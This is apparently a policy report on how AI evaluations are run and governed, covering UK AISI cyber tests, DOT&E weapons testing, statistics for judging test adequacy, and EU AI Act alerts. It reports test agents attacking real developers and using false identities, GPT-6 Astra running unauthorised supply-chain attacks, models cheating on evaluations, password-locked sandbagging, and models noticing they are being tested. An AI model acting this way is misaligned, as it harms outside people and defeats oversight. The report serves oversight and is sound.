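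DSIT said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. The report also consists mostly of aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out. A minister can use an average over many models to see where the technology is heading, but not to identify the company with the weakest safeguards or check whether a particular company fixed a particular flaw.

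One of the headline figures soon went out of date. According to the report, the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, which would make them almost three times as long after a year. In February 2026 the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make them almost six times as long.

The institute produces these estimates by working out how long each task takes a human expert, then finding the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The institute had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved all six every time. The institute acknowledged that its tasks were now too easy to measure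 the newest models properly.

Ministers also need to know which fields a test covers. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind covered five fields, so the two estimates measured different things.

### The 32-step attack

The institute also uses larger tests in its reports on single models. The best known is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without login details and must work through 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

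AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is also worth reporting because an intruder who gets two thirds of the way through a network may already have done serious damage.

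The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, much the same conclusion that it and CAISI later drew about Kimi K3. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, which made the attack easier than a real one, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. But the institute also capped the computing each attempt could use, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap, so the test may have understated its ability. Because these two limitations skew the result in opposite directions, an official cannot correct it simply by adding a safety margin.

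Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the institute also warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that people who disagreed about the model were often discussing different versions, and that Anthropic gave its selected partners the stronger one. A minister who had read only the April post would therefore have underestimated the version already in use.

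GPT-5.5's score also changed. The Decoder reported two successes in ten, and the institute reported three in its May post without explaining the difference.

### A network without a planted route

The Last Ones had deliberate weaknesses for a model to find. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route through it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

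The "five hours" in the headlines was the fastest run. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but nobody watching it. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into.

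The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, published advice on the same day. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He told organisations to disconnect anything that did not need internet access, take offline any old systems they could not maintain, and deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

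### The incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, for example by taking actions outside the scope of a task. Four days later, agents in one of its tests began doing this on the live internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

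Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The overall figure of ten runs in 122 hides this difference because it combines their runs with 44 runs of five other models. The 21 per cent figure is a shaky estimate because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

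The institute accepted part of the blame. It had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do. It had also not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But the institute had not specifically told the agents to leave people on the internet alone.

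Security staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. They noticed it through general monitoring of the institute's systems, because the test itself had no monitoring. The institute promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests live, and check that each task could be solved as intended. It also began searching its records for earlier cases, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

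There is some evidence that the institute followed through. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, and in October it published an update on its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. But the set-up error in Zero Energy suggests its checks still missed things. In August the institute said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review. The two were still discussing the review's scope.

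### Conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra

The institute next tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through simulated public software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the task to certain local systems.

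The test's design may have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The main limitation, according to the institute, was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It said in its system card that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra kept more closely to what its developer and users wanted. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The security company Socket reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card also described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks, but that the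 launch announcement left them out.

Both results could be correct. Attacking someone would rarely help a model complete an ordinary programming task, but a difficult hacking challenge rewards it for finding any way through. OpenAI's test is therefore more useful to a minister deciding whether civil servants may use Astra to write ordinary code, while the institute's result matters more to a department that wants to let the model work on security problems without close supervision.

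### What the reports say about fixes

A developer can patch a flaw in a filter, but it cannot easily remove a model's skill at hacking without making the model less useful to defenders. The developer can limit who uses the model and add safeguards, while other organisations improve their own security. The institute's two posts on Mythos Preview advise those organisations on measures such as installing updates and keeping proper logs. The posts do not record what Anthropic did about the results or whether the institute thought it was enough.

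After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, with extra checks for customers who wanted wider access. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for two weeks. The institute had switched the safeguards off, so its results neither support nor contradict OpenAI's reply. Repeating the test on the public version would help to check OpenAI's claim.

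The findings on unauthorised behaviour are also hard to resolve. The institute said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block what Astra did, and that users might also need to isolate and monitor the model. It reported no tests of that combination. Anthropic said in its review of other incidents that it had not yet assessed the transcripts from the institute's July test but planned to.

So far the institute has documented repairs to its own tests more fully than any repairs to the models. If its 2026 findings were written up in the same format as the specimen record for the email assistant, most would have good entries for the finding and the method, an entry for the developer's response based on the developer's own account, and the status "open".

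The government could track its own response more easily. When the institute published the Zero Energy results, millions of people still could not use many of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services after a cyber attack the previous week. Ministers could require every department to report which of the NCSC's measures it had taken and to name an official to accept the risk of any old system that stayed online.

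### Inside a ministry or under its own law

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called the institute one of two "independent testing firms", and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* called it a "watchdog". The institute is part of the government, though it is independent of the companies. Parliament could make it a statutory body, with duties and protections set out in law.

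The present arrangement has practical advantages. Developers give the institute unreleased models and let it switch off their filters, which they might be less willing to do for a body that had to publish everything or could punish them. The institute can consult the NCSC while designing a test and tell the Prime Minister the result before anyone else hears it. It also argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security expertise to their tests.

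That last advantage does not depend on being in a ministry. GAO, which works for Congress, has audited the classified assessments of American nuclear weapons. Trust does not always secure access either, since Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A legal right to test models would be more reliable, although a company could still comply slowly or provide only the minimum.

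The main argument for independence is that a minister could put pressure on the institute over its results. The minister responsible for AI wants the technology to produce growth, as Kanishka Narayan said when he welcomed the Trends Report, and so has a reason to prefer good news. DSIT's press release stated that every system remained vulnerable, so it gives no sign that anyone hid the bad news. But readers cannot check whether the institute came under pressure over results it never published.

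The August incident report is evidence that the institute can criticise itself from inside government, and it did so within a week. Staying silent would have been hard, however, because the agents had acted in public and the institute had to warn the people the agents had contacted. A poor test that harmed nobody outside the institute would create less pressure to publish.

A body can be independent without having the power to regulate. The NTSB is independent of the US Department of Transportation and does not regulate anyone. A short British law could leave the institute's staff, secret information and links to the NCSC where they are. It could also require the institute to send each report unaltered to the minister and to a committee of Parliament, with a classified annex where necessary, and to publish a list of the developers that had refused it access.

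## Pentagon test reports, and how an evaluator can judge its own methods

Since 1983, the Pentagon has had a test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that reports on whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The office is independent of the weapons programmes it judges but does not regulate them. Before Congress created it, troops sometimes received weapons that had not been adequately tested. POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, gives the M16 rifle as an example.

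Under *10 U.S.C. § 139*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The president can dismiss the director, but must give both Houses of Congress the reasons.

### Two separate verdicts

When operational testing of a major weapons programme ends, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the director to write a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". A weapon is effective if it can carry out its mission, and suitable if it is also reliable, safe and available often enough for troops to depend on it.

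The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. Congress must receive it in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary, who may attach comments. The department cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production until the committees have the report. But the law does not require the verdicts to be favourable, so the department can still buy a weapon that the director thinks does not work.

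The director also judges whether the planned testing is adequate before it starts, because nobody may begin an operational test of a major programme until the director has approved the plan in writing. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test unless the department plans for them to operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

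DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates the testing in 26 evaluations as adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, which DOT&E describes as comparable to the previous nine years. Testing fell short for reasons that included too little data, poor simulations, unrealistic conditions, and test versions that differed from what the troops would receive. A test of an AI model can have any of these problems.

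### An F-35 verdict withheld

DOT&E would not give the second verdict in one case in *F-35 Lightning II*, the annual report's entry on the fighter. The entry covers software version 30R08, the last planned for aircraft with the older of two sets of onboard computers. The F-35 programme had planned three iterations of this software and a release to squadrons in March 2023. By the end of September 2025, the programme had gone through at least thirteen iterations and still had not released the software.

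The test team halted testing in February 2024 because of critical faults and unstable software, and allowed limited testing to resume in October. Dedicated operational tests began only in September 2025, the last month of the financial year. DOT&E concluded that it was "unable to assess" the software's operational effectiveness because testing had been inadequate.

It still reported that testers had filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 during the year, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Flights with unfinished software can reveal faults but not how the finished version would perform in a realistic battle.

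Cyber testing of the F-35 also fell short. The test team carried out three of the nine events planned for the year, mainly because it had lost staff. It could test only on permanently grounded aircraft that engineers also needed for software development, so it had to avoid attacks that might disrupt the aircraft.

DOT&E also found that the programme's reliability figures make the aircraft look more stable than it is. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not record these resets automatically, and pilots tend to underreport them.

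The entry ends with recommendations, and DOT&E marks those it has made before. Three recommendations, on cyber testing, cyber repairs and software metrics, had appeared in every annual report since fiscal 2022. This lets members of Congress see that the problems have gone unresolved for years. NSM-25 would not have guaranteed that they could see the same about problems with AI models.

### The 2025 staff cuts

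On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The reorganisation left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

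The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It later regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E itself had decided that some no longer needed its oversight.

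Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in areas they did not know well. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some required tests by using a fast-track route for buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. It adds that GAO had identified a risk, not a case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected fault.

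Hegseth defends the cuts on grounds of speed. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since troops are also in danger while they wait years for a better weapon. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not, because the armed services would keep testing their own weapons (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

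The strongest argument against the cuts is that the damage is hard to measure. The share of tests that DOT&E rated adequate hardly changed in fiscal 2025, but that figure does not account for programmes it had stopped watching or flaws that an overworked reviewer missed. Congress had asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 DOT&E had missed the deadline.

On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, restricted public access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald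 Norcross objected, saying that publication helps ensure critical deficiencies get fixed.

The security argument is plausible for future reports but weak for old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. In mid-August, POGO found many of the files still on the department's website, although the links to them were gone, and put copies online. POGO argues that the removal breaks two laws, one requiring an unclassified annual report and another requiring the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

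### Two verdicts on an AI model

An AI evaluator could adopt the Pentagon's two verdicts without the rest of its system. One verdict would cover what the model did, and the other would cover whether the tests could support the conclusion.

Judging the test separately from the model's result matters most when the model fails, because a summary might use the same words for a failure in a rigorous test, which is reassuring, and a failure in a weak one, which shows almost nothing. A test's flaws matter less when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a realistic network, it has shown that it can, unless a flaw in the test is what let it in.

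The evaluator should therefore say whether its tests were adequate to support each conclusion, rather than give one verdict for the whole report. It can judge this by checking its tests for six possible weaknesses.

### Whether the task measures the risk

A test is valid if its score depends on the danger it is supposed to measure. It is doubtful that scores on a chemistry quiz such as DualChem do. To check this, the evaluator can write down every step between a correct answer and the harm, then run a trial to see whether people with the AI model get further along those steps than people without it.

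In its draft guidance of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, NIST tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. Benchmark designers often don't define what they want to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were meant to measure something vague, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition. Only about 16 per cent of the 445 came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models.

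The scoring can also be wrong even when the task is right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on a set of airline customer-service tasks, because some of the requests were impossible and the scoring gave credit for leaving the database unchanged. Running a do-nothing agent takes little effort, and every evaluator should do it before testing a real model.

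### Whether elicitation was strong enough

Elicitation is strong enough when more effort would no longer change the conclusion. The evaluator can test this by plotting the success rate against computing time, number of attempts or weeks of staff work. If the success rate is still rising when the money runs out, as it was in UK AISI's first network tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

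*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (US AI Safety Institute, January 2025) shows how much a test result can depend on the testers' effort. The best existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of attempts. The best of the new attacks that specialists developed for that model succeeded in 81 per cent. An official who saw only the first figure would have greatly overestimated the agent's security.

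Evaluators can also practise on a model whose hidden ability they already know about. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij, Teoh and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Better prompts were enough to recover the skill on multiple-choice questions. On coding tasks, only further training recovered it from the models that hid it best. An evaluator that has relied on prompts alone should say so, especially if the developer did not allow further training.

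### Whether a repeat would agree

A result is repeatable if the same team would get a similar answer by running the test again, and a different team would get a similar answer using its own tasks and software. The first team can reduce the effect of chance by running the test more times, but only a second team can show how much the result depends on the first team's choices.

Mythos Preview completed the attack on UK AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten a month later. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference, so these results don't establish that the model's success rate doubled.

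The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit a small number of attempts reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 11 to 60 per cent for three successes in ten, and about 31 to 83 per cent for six in ten. A true rate of 45 per cent for both versions would be well within both ranges.

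Two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. If they were equally capable and produced nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18 per cent of the time. The estimated improvement is 30 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval is wide, from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 60.

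The two results therefore neither establish an improvement nor rule one out. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that it was better.

The Wilson formula is more useful than the simpler textbook one for results like these. When an attack fails in all ten attempts, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the attack could never work, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28 per cent.

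The same caution applies to the Pentagon's test results. DOT&E found four of 11 weapons effective in fiscal 2025, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. If the 11 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 15 to 65 per cent, so the drop could easily be chance. They were not, which weakens the comparison further.

None of these intervals shows how a model would do on a different network. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range the set represents. Officials usually need the second figure, which is usually more uncertain. A thousand attempts on a single simulated network would give a very precise success rate for that network but little idea of the rate for others.

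### Whether the model had seen the answers

A model may do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, which evaluators call contamination. They can look for it by comparing scores on public and private tests, as Håvard Tveit Ihle did for Chinese models, or by removing information that a model would need to solve the problem honestly.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used the second method in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models the description of a software fault from SWE-Bench Verified and asked which file contained it, without showing them the code. The best model was right 76 per cent of the time, while the best result on projects outside the benchmark was 53 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the models' general familiarity with popular projects, but that familiarity would also inflate their scores.

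CAISI used this benchmark to compare American and Chinese models in 2025. Contamination makes the scores a poor guide to how well any of the models would repair a government department's private software. CAISI's ranking may still be right, because models from both countries had probably seen the same public code.

### Cheating, and noticing the test

A model cheats when it gets credit without doing what the test is meant to measure. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) describes the cases CAISI found in its own tests. Some agents looked up solutions to hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness they were supposed to find, or copied a fix from a later version of the software.

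The main check is to read the logs, but these can be too long for people to read in full. CAISI searched them with AI tools and had staff review the results. Evaluators can also turn off internet access, as UK AISI did after its incident in July 2026, and state clearly what the model may not do. They should publish the score with and without the suspicious runs, because people can disagree about what counts as cheating, given that a real attacker would not care whether a model got into a network by the intended route.

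A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human participants and 50 per cent by chance.

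A model may recognise a test without acting differently because of it. An evaluator can check by making the test more or less realistic and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Developers can go further because they have access to the model's internal workings. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and that misbehaviour increased in some cases. A government evaluator without that access can report how often a model mentioned being tested, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

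### Whether the test was too easy

A test is too easy when a model solves nearly all of it, because a much stronger model would get almost the same score. The evaluator should check how the model did on the hardest tasks and how many of those there are. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's cyber tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent (0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61).

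METR, the non-profit evaluator, has been open about reaching this limit. Like UK AISI, it estimates how long a task a model can complete, but at a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to make the model fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and gives Mythos Preview's result as "at least" 16 hours.

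That wording is a good example for reports to officials. A minister who reads "at least 16 hours" can see that the evaluator needs harder tasks. If the report said only "16 hours", the next model could look no better than this one.

### Likelihood and confidence

Officials often ask for a prediction as well as a test result, and a prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies, distinguishes between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. An analyst who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can have high confidence that the likelihood of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent.

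The directive gives each phrase for likelihood a percentage range. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader could otherwise take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that the chance of an attack is almost zero.

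The statement below applies this rule to an invented model. Its results match those in the worked example.

> Example Model 5 can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help once it has initial access. It did so in 6 of 10 attempts with the developer's safeguards off (95 per cent interval: 31 to 83 per cent). The tests were adequate for this conclusion, but not to show whether the model could beat active defenders, because the simulated network had none, or that it is better than Example Model 4, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools. The model was still improving when it reached the spending limit, so the success rate could be higher with more computing. The developer did not allow fine-tuning. A second team built its own network, where the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Neither network had ever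 been online. Staff read all the logs and excluded an eleventh run, in which the model found a password that a tester had left behind. In two runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. The model often completed every step, so this test could not measure a much stronger model. It is likely (55 to 80 per cent) that criminals will use a model with this ability to take over a company network within a year. The evaluator has low confidence in that estimate because it has little information about which models criminals can obtain, but high confidence in the finding about the model's ability because two teams reached it on separate networks.

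An official with one minute can read the first two paragraphs. The third gives a technical adviser enough detail to challenge the first two. The statement also shows why a single confidence level for the whole report would be misleading, because it combines a solid finding with an uncertain prediction.

### Who should write the statement

The testers know best what went wrong, but they also have the most to lose by admitting it. An institute that calls its own tests inadequate may find it harder to get funding or access to the next model. Staff may also sincerely overrate a test that took them five months to build.

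An evaluator may also be tempted to overstate the limits of its testing. DOT&E uses the same annual report to judge the adequacy of testing and to ask for better test ranges, more realistic targets and more trained staff. These requests may well be justified, but an office that wants a larger budget has a reason to stress what it could not test. Readers can guard against this by asking whether a limitation affects a particular conclusion or only appears in a general list.

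The Pentagon deals with part of the problem by dividing the work. The armed services' test agencies carry out most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests and evaluates the results. DOT&E therefore mostly judges other people's work, although it has some stake in the plans it approved. In the introduction to its latest report, the acting director wrote that the office "maintained its objectivity and independence" during the year of the cuts. GAO's audit found that the office had less capacity to oversee testing, and this is more useful evidence because it came from outside the office.

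For AI, the testers should probably write the factual part of the statement, such as how long they spent on elicitation and which runs they excluded. Someone outside the test team should judge whether the testing was adequate, after seeing the logs and choosing some runs to repeat. That reviewer could come from another agency, an allied institute or one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. The reviewer should also approve the plan beforehand, because adding 30 attempts to a plan is much less trouble than discovering after the model's release that ten were too few.

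The developer should be able to correct errors and attach comments, but not write or edit the verdict. The rule that keeps weapons manufacturers out of operational tests would be too strict here, since developers often have to run the model for the evaluator or explain how its safeguards work. A statement could list what the developer did.

A warning about a model due for release in three days cannot wait for outside review. The testers could send their own statement, mark the adequacy verdict "provisional" and give a date for the review.

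A legal guarantee of independence would help the reviewer but would not be enough. The law on DOT&E also requires the director to have enough staff and funding, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, but Hegseth still cut the office to 30 civilian posts. An auditor who answers to the legislature, as GAO does, could check each year whether the reviewers of AI tests had enough staff and access to do their job.

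## Expert alerts to the European Commission

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can send the EU AI Office a technical warning about an AI model. The warning can start a legal procedure in which the European Commission may demand changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market. By contrast, the Pentagon may still buy a weapon after its test office reports that the weapon does not work.

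### Who can send an alert

The AI Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The panel can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, a category that carries extra duties. It does not have to prove the danger before sending an alert.

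The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information its members gathered themselves. But an alert can meet these requirements without giving the model's version, the number of attempts or the uncertainty.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's working rules, requires a majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, to vote for an alert. The rules include no formal way for a smaller group to pass on its view. In the American nuclear assessment, by contrast, the president receives each laboratory director's own opinion even when the directors disagree.

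During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

The rules also reserve at least four fifths of the places for people from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and normally at least one for each country. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that these quotas could keep out people with direct experience of testing advanced models. Zenner also asked whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert. The European Commission did appoint one from each. It lists the evaluation of models' capabilities among the panel's areas of expertise. Most members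 work in universities.

If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. For confidentiality, only the member leading the work and up to two contributors may see them. If an alert depended on such documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who had not read them.

### Two weeks to respond

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its legal powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information.

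If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it closes the alert, the rules do not require it to inform the Board or give the panel a reason. When the office refuses a request for documents, however, it must explain the refusal to the panel and report regularly to the Board on such decisions, so a closed alert could leave less of a record than a refused request.

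The public might not hear of an alert. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential information, but alerts are not on the list of things to publish. An alert might count as an opinion, though this is unclear from the rules.

### From questions to a recall

The AI Office will often begin by asking for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's safety documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

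The office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the Board, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

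The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer gives its own staff. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which helps keep the questions secret. Neither the US centre nor UK AISI has comparable powers.

When choosing outside experts to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It may also appoint a member of the panel, including one who argued for the alert. Under the panel's rules, the Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise the member's current work for the panel. The rules do not require it to check whether work on the alert would compromise the evaluation, although a member who has persuaded 30 colleagues that a model is dangerous may find it hard to report otherwise.

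Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties under the Act, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so an alert and a set of documents are not enough. A developer that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*.

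Neither implementing regulation sets a deadline for finishing an evaluation, so a developer could replace the model before the Commission acts. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### Binding commitments

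During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the developer can also offer to fix the problem. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies being investigated can offer to change their conduct.

Suppose an evaluation shows that a model helps users break into company networks, and the developer promises to add a filter by 1 March. The Commission's decision would record what the developer had to do and that the Commission considered it sufficient. The decision would supply the mitigation decision and the developer's response in the specimen record for the email assistant. Because the filter would not be voluntary, the developer could not quietly drop it.

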